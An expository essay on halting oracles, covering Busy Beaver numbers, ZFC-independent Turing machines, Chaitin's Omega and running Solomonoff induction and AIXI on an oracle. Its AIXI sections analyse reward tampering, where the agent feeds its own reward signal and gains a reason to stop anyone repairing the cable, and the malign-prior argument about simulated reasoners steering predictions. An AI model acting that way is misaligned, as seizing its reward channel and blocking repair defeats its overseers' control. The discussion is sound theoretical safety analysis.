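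Counting also reduces the number of queries needed, which matters if each one uses a lot of resources. Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues studied when a user needs fewer queries than questions. For the halting problem, n queries can settle 2ⁿ − 1 questions. With 1,048,575 programs, the first query is whether a program that runs them all side by side, and stops once 524,288 have halted, will ever stop. Nineteen more queries, halving the range each time, give the exact number that halt. The user then runs the programs until that many have halted, and the rest never will. This method takes fewer queries but more running time, so it would suit only a civilization that could wait.

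How much errors matter depends on their pattern. Suppose the oracle gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each query, even when the same question is repeated. A 256-bit search would then have about two chances in a trillion of getting every bit right. Asking each question 21 times and taking the majority answer reduces the risk of any wrong bit to about 1 in 3,000, but takes 5,376 queries.

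Repeating a question doesn't help if the oracle always gives the same wrong answer. In a search, a false "yes" about whether a solution exists is easy to catch because the string it leads to will fail the check. A false "no" is harder to catch because waiting can never confirm a "no", as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out. The civilization might abandon a problem that has a solution, or accept a design that works but is not the best.

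An oracle that answered almost all halting questions correctly might still add nothing to what ordinary computers can do. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that, for one standard type of Turing machine, an ordinary program can decide halting for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the machines get larger. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) cites their theorem among several similar results. The oracle could be useless if it failed on the machines that such a program can't decide.

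### Compared with a fast method for NP-complete problems

A much weaker device, one that solves NP-complete problems quickly, would provide many of these benefits. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Satisfiability is one example. Another is a halting problem with a time limit: given a program that may guess at some steps, can any sequence of guesses make it halt within n steps? *Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (2022) proves that this problem is NP-complete, provided the time limit counts towards the size of the input. The device would therefore act like a halting oracle restricted to computations of manageable length.

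In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson argues that even this would change the world far more than better flight schedules would. He writes that "we would be almost like gods" if knowing something meant knowing its shortest efficient description. For example, people could quickly find the smallest logic circuit that outputs a table of past stock prices, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. He thinks it conceivable that they could analyze those circuits to make money on Wall Street, retrace evolution or write another Shakespeare play.

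The table compares the two devices, assuming that the fast method is also fast in practice.

| Task | Fast method for NP-complete problems | Halting oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Find a 256-bit solution that is quick to check | Yes | Yes |
| Find a proof of manageable length, if there is one | Yes | Yes |
| Establish that a statement has no proof of any length | No | Yes |
| Play perfect chess on boards of any size, with no limit on moves | No | Yes |
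| Find the shortest program for given data, with no limit on running time | No | Yes |
| Decide whether any computable sequence is bounded | No | No |

In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel described how a fast method for finding proofs could replace much of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. The mathematician would set a limit on proof length so large that, if the machine found no proof within it, there would be no reason to think further about the problem. A halting oracle would remove the need for a limit. The chess entry follows from a theorem, cited by Aaronson, that perfect play on boards of any size takes exponential time if there is no limit on moves. That would remain true even if P equalled NP.

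Aaronson proposes treating the difficulty of NP-complete problems as a physical principle. His concrete version concerns a network of 10⁸ points, with links between some pairs. He assumes that no physical procedure can determine in general, within 10⁸⁰ seconds and with at least a 2/3 chance of being right, whether some 10⁷ of the points are all linked to one another. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) applies a similar principle to physics, counting it against a theory if someone could use it to solve NP-complete problems efficiently. A usable halting oracle would violate Aaronson's assumption with one query, although the list of links in that query could take up about 600 terabytes. If such a group exists, the user could find it with another 10⁸ queries, by going through the points one by one and removing each if the oracle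 confirmed that a group would remain without it.

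## Busy Beaver numbers, Chaitin's Omega and the reach of axioms

For some tiny programs, no known method can decide whether they halt. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó devised a way to measure how quickly the difficulty grows with program size. The *Busy Beaver number* BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state, two-symbol Turing machine takes when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether any n-state, two-symbol machine halts on a blank tape, because a machine still running after BB(n) steps will run forever.

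BB(n) eventually exceeds every function f that a program can compute. We can assume that f never decreases, because otherwise we can replace f(n) with the largest of f(1), f(2), …, f(n). For any n, we can build a machine that uses n states to write n marks on the tape, then calculates f(2n) and counts up to it before halting. The rules for calculating and counting are the same for every n, so they need a fixed number of states, c. The whole machine has n + c states and takes more than f(2n) steps. If n is at least c, then n + c is at most 2n, so BB(n + c) > f(2n) ≥ f(n + c). So BB(m) > f(m) for every m ≥ 2c.

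### Five states and six

The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it to be the longest-running one. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that no five-state machine runs longer before halting.

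A five-state machine has ten rules with 21 options each, which makes 16,679,880,978,201 possible machines. The collaborators reduced these to 181,385,789 by filling in a machine's rules only as its run required them. They then wrote *deciders*, programs that determine whether machines in large families halt. Most of their deciders try to prove that a machine never halts by finding a set of tape configurations that it starts in, can never leave, and cannot halt in. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including one that settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

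In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys formalized the whole argument in Coq, a proof checker since renamed Rocq. According to BusyBeaverWiki, volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean in July 2026, and Marcelo Fornet produced most of the translation with Anthropic's Claude.

BB(6) is far larger. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10, also due to mxdys. The expression 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. If the value of a tower of eight tens is the number of tens in a second tower, and the value of the second is the number of tens in a third, then BB(6) is larger than the value of the third.

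On October 30, 2026, 608 six-state machines remained unclassified, counting equivalent machines once. The figure at the end of 2025 was 1,326, according to BusyBeaverWiki. Much of the recent progress came from using AI solvers.

One of the remaining machines is Antihydra. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces its behavior to a rule for two numbers, h and c, which start at 8 and 0. Each round adds 2 to c if h is even or subtracts 1 if h is odd, then adds half of h, rounded down, to h. The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90. The machine halts if c ever reaches −1, which would mean that odd values had outnumbered even ones by more than two to one.

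It almost certainly never does. Suppose that odd and even came up like heads and tails, and let p be the chance that c ever drops 1 below its current value. Half the time it drops at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then drop by 1 three times, so p = 1/2 + p³/2, which gives p ≈ 0.618. Simulations have taken c past 2³⁷, and under the same assumption the chance of falling to −1 from there would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28.7 billion. But h follows a fixed rule, and nobody can prove that its odd and even values stay balanced. The problem is difficult in a similar way to the Collatz conjecture, and Brubaker's *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* describes it as apparently beyond any known mathematical technique.

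A halting oracle would settle Antihydra with one query and could identify the six-state champion with about 112 queries. There are 25¹² six-state machines, or roughly 2⁵⁶, so 56 queries are enough to count how many halt. The civilization could then write a program that runs all of them in parallel until that many have stopped, and use 56 more queries to identify which one stops last. It would know BB(6) only as that machine's running time. Another 3,322 queries would give the last thousand digits, but the civilization could never write out the whole number.

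*Beeping Busy Beaver* numbers extend the idea to second-level oracles. Each is the latest step at which any n-state machine last visits a chosen state, ignoring machines that return to it forever. These numbers eventually exceed every function that a program with a halting oracle can compute. Even so, volunteers had proved by August 2026 that the four-state value is 32,779,478.

### Values that ZFC cannot prove

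A program can search through all possible proofs from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and halt if it finds a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The program runs forever if and only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it cannot prove that this program runs forever.

Suppose the program is a Turing machine with n states and ZFC could prove that BB(n) equals some number b. ZFC could then also prove that the machine finds no contradiction within b steps and therefore never halts. This would prove ZFC's consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(n), even though BB(n) is a definite whole number.

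*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine whose behavior ZFC cannot settle. The machine has 7,910 states and relies on a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of searching for contradictions in ZFC directly. Aaronson acknowledged in *Three announcements* that showing ZFC cannot prove the machine runs forever required an additional assumption about very large infinite sets. Within days, Stefan O'Rear removed the need for that assumption with a machine that does search for contradictions directly. The table follows the records in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

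| Date | States | Discoverer | Recorded use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None |
| May 2016 | 1,919, then 748 | Stefan O'Rear | None |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel | None |
| July–August 2024 | 643, then 636 | Rohan Ridenour | None |
| July–August 2025 | 588, 549, then 432 | Andrew J. Wade | None |
| October 11, 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid | None |
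| October 13, 2026 | 254 | Mira | ChatGPT for the discovery, Claude for the formal proof |
| October 19, 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT for the discovery, GPT and Claude for the formal proof |
| October 21, 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Claude for the formal proof |

AI helped halve the record in about a month, after more than a year without progress. Before the table's October entries, Mira had announced machines with 387, 314 and 256 states, found with GPT-6 Astra in the last nine days of September. AI also did much of the work of turning the latest constructions into proofs that a computer can check.

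Much of the saving comes from having the machine search the theorems of a simpler theory instead of ZFC's. This works as long as mathematicians can prove that the simpler theory is consistent exactly if ZFC is. For the 230-state machine, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, describes a theory that seems to have just one axiom scheme, a template that generates infinitely many axioms.

A smaller machine, with 192 states, followed on November 16. It halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. theHigherGeometer reports that GPT-6 Astra supplied the informal idea for a new theorem behind the machine, and that Claude Fable 5.2 turned the argument into Lean code. ZFC can prove New Foundations consistent, so this machine doesn't lower the threshold for ZFC.

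The true threshold is from 6 to 215. It is at least 6 because the proof for BB(5) can be carried out in ZFC. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that the threshold is at most 20. After the new bound for BB(6), he raised the possibility in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the threshold is 7, 8 or 9.

### Asking an oracle whether ZFC is consistent

A civilization with a halting oracle could ask whether the 215-state machine, defined by its table of 430 rules, halts. If it does, ZFC is inconsistent. The civilization could then make further queries, using the bit-by-bit method described earlier, to find a shortest proof of a contradiction, and could ask which weaker lists of axioms are consistent.

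Most mathematicians would expect the answer "runs forever". The civilization would then know that ZFC never leads to a contradiction. It would also know that every Π₁ statement provable in ZFC is true. If such a statement were false, some number would be a counterexample, and ZFC could prove this by calculation, so it would prove both the statement and its negation.

Consistency doesn't guarantee as much for other theorems. Adding to ZFC the false axiom that the 215-state machine halts leaves it consistent, because a contradiction in the enlarged theory would let ZFC prove its own consistency. A consistent theory can therefore prove that a program halts when it runs forever. The oracle could check any one theorem of this kind, but whether every program that ZFC proves to halt does halt is a Π₂ question, which a second-level oracle could answer. None of these answers would establish that the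 sets ZFC describes exist.

The civilization could now adopt "ZFC is consistent" as a new axiom. The enlarged theory has a very short proof that the 215-state machine never halts. But it cannot settle its own consistency, so the civilization would need another query and another axiom, and so on.

In the thesis that introduced oracles, Turing examined how far such additions could go without an oracle. He continued them through infinitely many stages, numbered by ordinals. In modern terms, he proved that every true Π₁ statement has a proof at some code for the ordinal ω + 1. But the code depends on the statement, and verifying the code is as hard as establishing that the statement is true.

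The civilization would still lack a proof from its old axioms, ZFC, that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists. Stronger axioms can provide one. For instance, ZFC plus an axiom that certain very large infinite sets exist can prove that ZFC is consistent. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that searches one such theory for contradictions. If the oracle answered that this machine never halts, both that theory and ZFC would be consistent, although the large sets might still not exist.

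The oracle's bit also doesn't explain why ZFC has no contradictions. Set theorists already have a partial explanation, in which sets form in stages, each built from sets at earlier stages, and the axioms describe the result. A trustworthy oracle would give people who doubt this picture strong new evidence that the axioms are at least consistent, but they wouldn't learn whether the picture is right.

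A Busy Beaver number would be a much more powerful axiom. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Oscar Cunningham observed that the basic axioms of arithmetic, plus the true value of BB(215), prove that ZFC is consistent. The same value would settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other conjecture whose machine has at most 215 states. But the obvious proofs involve running a machine for BB(215) steps, so asking the oracle about each conjecture would be incomparably faster.

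### Chaitin's Omega

In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin defined a number that compactly encodes which programs halt. His definition uses a universal machine, which can run any program, and chooses each bit of the machine's program by a coin toss. The machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of a longer one. *Omega* (Ω) is the probability that the machine eventually halts. The probability of getting a given program of k bits is 2⁻ᵏ, so Ω is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all programs that halt. Its value depends on the choice of universal machine.

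The first n binary digits of Ω decide halting for every program of up to n bits:

1. Let Ωₙ be the number formed by the first n digits. Ω then lies between Ωₙ and Ωₙ + 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Run all programs side by side. Whenever a program of k bits halts, add 2⁻ᵏ to a running total.
3. Wait for the total to reach Ωₙ. This must happen, because the total climbs towards Ω, which is larger than Ωₙ.
4. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will never halt. If it did, it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω.

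For example, if the first three digits are 101, Ω is between 5/8 and 3/4. Once the total has reached 5/8, another halting program of three bits or fewer would bring it to at least 3/4, which is more than Ω.

The difficulty is the wait in step 3, which cannot end before every halting program of up to n bits has stopped. The longest of their running times grows faster than any computable function of n, just as Busy Beaver numbers do. Suppose the universal machine accepts any six-state Turing machine as a 60-bit program, which is possible because there are only about 2⁵⁶ of them. The wait for the first 60 digits would then be longer than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Those digits determine whether Antihydra halts, but no civilization limited to ordinary computers could extract the answer this way. Such a civilization would also struggle to check digits that aliens offered as proof of owning a hypercomputer.

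With a halting oracle, a civilization could find Ω with one query per binary digit. For the first digit, it would ask about a program that computes the running total for Ω and halts if the total ever passes 1/2. If the program halts, the digit is 1 and the next query is about 3/4; if not, the digit is 0 and the next query is about 1/4. But the civilization would have little practical use for the digits, since it could ask the oracle about any program directly.

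### What axioms can prove about complexity and Omega

Chaitin also proved an incompleteness theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given file. For every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check, there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove that any particular file has complexity above L. If it could, a program could search the theory's proofs for the first one of this kind and print the file it concerns. The program needs to contain only the axioms, L and a few instructions, so for a large enough L it is shorter than L bits. The file's complexity would then be below L, and the theory could prove this too by working through the program's steps, so it would be inconsistent.

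For ZFC and a compact programming language, L is probably not very large. The 215-state machine's table fits in about 4,200 bits, which suggests that ten thousand bits would be ample for the program in the proof. Yet more than 99.999% of million-bit files have a complexity above 999,980, because there are too few shorter programs to print more than a tiny fraction of the files. ZFC cannot prove that any particular file is this complex. A halting oracle could confirm it for a given file with one query.

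A similar limit applies to Ω. Given its first n digits, a program could carry out the four steps above, list everything that the halting programs of up to n bits print, and print the first string missing from the list. That string has a complexity above n, so the digits themselves cannot have a description much shorter than n bits. But if a theory could prove all n digits, a short program could find them by searching its proofs. Chaitin showed that a theory whose theorems about arithmetic are true can determine only finitely many digits of Ω, wherever they occur in the expansion. He described the digits of Ω as mathematical facts that are true for no reason. A civilization might hope to find an explanation for ZFC's consistency that the oracle didn't provide, but most digits of Ω can't be derived from anything substantially simpler than the digits themselves.

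In 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu nevertheless calculated the first 64 binary digits of Ω for one universal machine, whose Ω is about 0.00787. They worked out whether each program halts for enough short programs, and showed that longer ones could not change those digits. This was feasible because short programs in that machine's language can do very little. They needed the halting answers to calculate the digits, so the digits didn't provide a shortcut to any of those answers.

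In 2000 Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC cannot determine any digit of Ω, even the first, provided that ZFC's theorems about arithmetic are true. The machine searches ZFC's theorems for a claim about a digit of its own Ω. If it found one, it would halt on extra programs, raising Ω by just enough to make the claim false. ZFC therefore cannot prove any such claim without proving something false. The first digit must be 0, because if it were 1, the running total would eventually pass 1/2 and ZFC could verify that by calculation. A halting oracle could confirm the 0 with one query.

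## Running ideal predictors and AIXI on an oracle

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used randomly chosen programs to predict how any sequence of data will continue. Marcus Hutter extended the method in 2000 to an agent called AIXI, which also chooses actions. Theorists treat both the predictor and the agent as ideals that real learning systems can only approximate. A civilization with a halting oracle could run the predictor, and a version of the agent, to any accuracy it liked.

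### Prediction with all programs

Solomonoff's probability for a string x is the chance that a random program makes the machine print something that begins with x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write it as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out programs with surplus bits at the end and includes programs that never stop printing. *Solomonoff induction* assigns probability M(xy)/M(x) to y coming next after x.

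Here is how the update works if only three programs fit the first two bits of data, 11.

| Program | Length | Output | Probability after 11 | After 111 | After 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 11111111… | 8/11 | 4/5 | 0 |
| B | 7 bits | 11101110… | 2/11 | 1/5 | 1 |
| C | 8 bits | 11011011… | 1/11 | 0 | 0 |

A starts with four times B's weight because it is two bits shorter. After 11, the chance that the next bit is 1 is 10/11, since A and B both print a 1 there. When the 1 arrives, C drops out, and the chance of another 1 is 4/5. The next bit is 0, which eliminates A and leaves only B. In the full sum, infinitely many longer programs also print 1110 and then continue in other ways, so B's probability would never reach 1.

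Solomonoff induction learns quickly. Hutter proved that it makes at most E + O(√E) errors, where E is the expected number of errors made by a predictor that knows the true probabilities from the start. If a program generates the data exactly, E is zero, and Rathmanner and Hutter show that the probabilities given to wrong next symbols add up to at most K ln 2 over the entire infinite sequence, where K is the length in bits of the shortest such program. For a 1,000-bit program, that limit is about 693. These guarantees cover any source that an ordinary program can simulate, including random ones, but the mixture contains no source that needs an oracle.

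No ordinary program can compute M. If one could, another program could use it to print a sequence bit by bit, printing 0 whenever M gives 1 a probability above 1/2 and printing 1 otherwise. M would give each printed bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the first t bits would be at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But this is impossible, because M's probability for those bits can never fall below the weight of the program that prints them, which is a positive number fixed by the program's length.

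An ordinary program can still approach M(x) from below by keeping a running total, as with Omega, that grows whenever a program finishes printing x. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can move up or down as they grow. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that these predictions are limit-computable.

With a halting oracle, the civilization can determine how close an approximation of M(x) is by asking whether the running total ever exceeds a given number. For a billion bits of data, it needs about 30 queries to find M(x) to within a factor of two, and ten more to narrow it to about one part in a thousand. Repeating this for x followed by a 1 lets it calculate the probability that the next bit is 1, using fewer than 100 queries in total.

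### From prediction to action

AIXI works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. An environment ν specifies how likely each sequence of percepts is, given a sequence of actions. AIXI doesn't know which environment it faces, so it uses a mixture,

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w_ν · ν(percepts | actions),

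where the weight w_ν is 2^(−K(ν)) and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. To choose an action in cycle t, with m as the last cycle it cares about, AIXI calculates

max over a_t, Σ over e_t, …, max over a_m, Σ over e_m of (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m | a₁…a_m)

and takes the action that gives the first maximum. The formula maximizes over actions, which the agent controls, and averages over percepts, which it doesn't. The two alternate because the agent can react to each percept before it acts again.

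For example, an agent might have two turns and two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. There is a 0.4 probability that the risky button gives 1 every time; otherwise it always gives 0. Pressing the safe button first has an expected total reward of 1.0, because the safe button is also the better choice on the second turn. Pressing the risky button first has an expected total reward of 0.4 × (1 + 1) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.1, because the agent can stay with the risky button if it gives a reward and switch if it doesn't. AIXI therefore presses the risky button first, although its immediate expected reward is lower. It explores when it expects the information to increase later rewards by more than the immediate reward it gives up.

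### Ties and survival

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) placed AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy. They proved that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine, and that exactly optimal behavior can require more than a halting oracle.

The first is ties between actions. In the most favorable version of AIXI, a halting oracle can calculate the value of each action to any number of digits. If two values differ, enough digits will show which is larger. If they are equal, the comparison never ends, because no number of matching digits proves them equal. Either action would be fine, but the agent cannot determine that it can stop comparing. Deciding whether the comparison ever ends takes a second-level oracle.

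The agent can avoid this by settling for a nearly optimal action. It calculates each action's value to within a small margin of error and takes the action with the highest estimate. The margin can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little value.

The other cause is that an environment is a program that may stop producing percepts. When Hutter extended AIXI to an endless future, with later rewards counting for less, his definition of value included only rewards in histories that continue forever. Finding such a value involves determining whether an environment produces percepts forever, a question of the form "for every step there exists a later output".

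This definition also leads to strange choices. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever without further reward. AIXI chooses the tiny reward because the definition assigns zero value to any history that ends.

They replaced the definition with a recursive one, in which the value of an action is the expected next reward plus the expected value of what follows. Each reward now counts when it arrives, whether or not the environment continues afterward. Because rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total, so a program can approximate the value from below and a halting oracle can determine it. The table lists an oracle strong enough for each case.

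| Calculation | Upper bound | Oracle that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictions | Δ₂ | Halting oracle |
| Recursive AIXI, nearly optimal | Δ₂ | Halting oracle |
| Recursive AIXI, exactly optimal | Δ₃ | Second-level oracle |
| Original AIXI with an endless future, nearly optimal | Δ₃ | Second-level oracle |
| Original AIXI with an endless future, exactly optimal | Δ₄ | Third-level oracle |

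These are upper bounds, and Leike and Hutter did not prove that exactly optimal recursive AIXI needs the second-level oracle. For the original definition, they showed that a halting oracle is not enough even for nearly optimal behavior on some universal machines.

### Which universal machine?

M and ξ both depend on the choice of universal machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. The choice matters little for prediction in the long run. One universal machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines raises the error bound by a constant. That constant could still be large compared with the amount of data a civilization has.

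AIXI has no such protection. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this with a "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any policy that a program can carry out, such as sitting still forever. The prior adds to the mixture an environment that behaves just like ξ as long as the agent obeys the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. This environment gets about 99% of the probability, and everything else shares 1%.

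Every environment keeps some positive weight, so this is still a valid universal mixture. But AIXI expects at most 0.01 from moving, out of a maximum of 1. If it expects more than that from sitting still, it will sit still, even if moving would earn the maximum. Experience doesn't correct the belief, because the punishing environment and ξ predict the same percepts until the agent moves. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but this doesn't in general extend to actions it never tries. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to sets of environments that do not contain the mixture.

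Leike and Hutter also constructed a universal machine that scrambles the agent's actions with every possible key, so that for a fixed lifetime all policies look equally good. Both constructions are contrived, and a civilization that wrote its hypotheses in an ordinary programming language would not choose either by accident. However, there is no accepted definition of a natural universal machine, and no theorem guarantees that a familiar-looking one behaves well. An oracle would carry out the calculation but would not help the civilization choose the machine.

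The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own estimates recommend. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp spends some periods seeking information instead of reward, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Leike and Hutter found a limit-computable version, which a halting oracle could run. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names another option, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Either method would break the dogma by testing it. A civilization might hesitate to let a powerful agent do this in the real world, where some actions really do cause permanent loss.

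### An agent outside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI calculates as if nothing in the environment could overwrite its policy. But a real AIXI would run on a physical oracle, and its formula doesn't account for the fact that an action that damaged the oracle would change how AIXI chose every later action.

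AIXI might still learn to avoid damage from hazards that give some warning. Its mixture includes environments in which certain actions lead to blank observations and zero reward from then on, and minor accidents would be evidence for those environments. This would not help if the first accident were fatal.

A deeper problem is that AIXI needs an oracle but its hypotheses are all ordinary programs, so none of them exactly describes a world that contains AIXI or other AIXIs. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct fix, *joint AIXI*, which treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and applies Solomonoff's method to the whole. They tested it on one of the simplest possible environments, which returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule.

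Such a sequence must be uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. They also showed that in environments without randomness, the failure disappears if the agent rescales its predictions so that the probabilities of all possible next symbols add up to 1.

They prefer a different fix, reflective AIXI, in which the agent and its environments use the same reflective oracle. This oracle avoids contradictions by answering some queries at random. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it considers, and a halting oracle would be enough to run it. They think its main weakness is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

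### Tampering with the reward

AIXI maximizes a number that arrives through an input channel. Suppose a civilization sends it a reward through a cable whenever a camera shows a working fusion reactor. The hypothesis that reward depends on reactors and the hypothesis that it depends on the signal in the cable then fit all the data equally well. They predict different results if AIXI feeds its own signal into the cable. If AIXI gives the second hypothesis enough weight, testing it is worthwhile for the same reason that the risky button was, and if the test succeeds, AIXI can collect the maximum reward without building anything. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from repairing the cable.

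In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Cohen said that an important question is how natural it is for an agent to arrive at "Do whatever maximizes reward" instead of what its supervisor hoped for. Better prediction does not solve this problem, because both hypotheses predict perfectly until someone interferes with the reward channel. An oracle would also make the agent better at finding ways to interfere.

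A civilization could remove the reward channel. Solomonoff induction by itself only predicts, and the knowledge-seeking agents that Leike and Hutter studied maximize information instead of reward. But a predictor doesn't build reactors, and an agent that seeks only information has no reason to build them unless they are informative. To make an agent pursue reactors themselves, the civilization would have to define a reactor in terms that apply inside every program in the mixture, including programs whose physics is nothing like the civilization's. AIXI's formula doesn't provide a way to do this.

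### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that such beings could deliberately steer the predictions, which would make the universal prior "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets the argument out at length. In outline:

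1. M weights programs by length and ignores how long they run. A universe with simple laws has a short program, even if life takes billions of years to appear in it.
2. Some of its inhabitants care about what happens in other universes, and they realize that someone elsewhere may use M to make important decisions.
3. They pick a place in their own universe that a short program could read as output, and they write there the data that such a user would observe.
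4. Their output matches the user's observations up to a crucial decision, and then departs from them in whatever way serves their aims.

Whether this works depends on the relative lengths of the two programs. The honest program has to specify the laws of the user's universe and locate the user's sensor within it, while the rival has to specify the laws of the other universe and locate the inhabitants' output. If the honest program took 700 bits and the rival 690, the rival would have 1,024 times the weight, and no data from before the crucial decision would distinguish them.

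The error bound doesn't rule this out. With an honest program of 700 bits, the probabilities of wrong symbols can add up to about 485 over all time. The bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, and a few errors at decisive moments might be enough.

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument because the rival program must also specify which sensor it is imitating. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that he now takes it more seriously because AIXI is detached from its world. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that a decision-maker is collecting its data, which could equally come from the inside of a star. The honest program therefore needs bits to locate a decision-maker. The rival program can leave out much of this information, because inhabitants who care only about influencing decisions would consider only data that decision-makers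 collect.

Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The other universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late moment takes extra bits. Its inhabitants would need great computing power and a strong interest in universes they can never visit, and they might have to coordinate with rivals trying the same thing. Their influence should also fade, because a program that departs from the truth at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. But this could take many years, and Wyeth thinks the influence would fade most slowly around important decisions.

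In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects that the inhabitants of a computable universe cannot calculate M, and so cannot simulate a world in which someone really uses it. A civilization that ran Solomonoff induction on a halting oracle would live in such a world. A computable universe's inhabitants could influence the civilization's predictions, since their universe is one of the programs in the mixture, but they could not run a simulation to find out which influence would benefit them.

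A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist doubts that the analogy holds, because the inhabitants are part of the mixture they would be reasoning about, and in such self-referential reasoning a small approximation error might completely change the outcome. Nobody has settled this by formalizing the argument.

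A civilization worried about this danger could restrict the predictor to programs of at most N bits that run for at most T steps. One commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that similar bounds still hold on the predictor's error relative to any program within those limits. This restricted predictor is decidable, so the oracle would only save time. A low enough T would exclude slow simulations of other universes, but another commenter noted that it would usually exclude a full simulation of our own too. The predictor would then have to rely on programs that take shortcuts, and its error would no longer be bounded relative to the true laws of physics.

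## What an agent with an oracle still cannot predict about itself

A civilization with a halting oracle could find out whether any ordinary program will ever stop, or ever do anything else that an observer would recognize when it happened. But the civilization's own plans are no longer ordinary programs once they depend on the oracle's answers. Suppose a research institute consults the oracle every year and uses the answer to choose its next project. The oracle is not guaranteed to answer the same questions about the institute, and no machine that uses the oracle can answer them for every process that consults it.

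### The halting proof with an oracle added

An A-machine is any machine that may consult the halting oracle, A. The proof reuses H and D from Turing's argument about ordinary programs, but makes both of them A-machines.

1. Suppose that some A-machine H correctly decides halting for all A-machines.
2. Build D from H as before, so that D does the opposite of what H predicts for a machine given its own text. Whenever H consults the oracle, D puts the same question to A.
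3. D consists of ordinary rules plus questions to A, so D is an A-machine, and H has to be right about it.
4. Given its own text, D makes H wrong, so no such H exists.

The proof does not depend on which questions A can answer. A second-level oracle decides halting for every A-machine, but by the same proof, no machine using that oracle can decide halting for all machines that use it. Every stronger oracle has the same limitation. The argument also applies to events other than halting. If H were designed to predict whether a plan would ever launch a starship, D could launch one exactly when H output "never".

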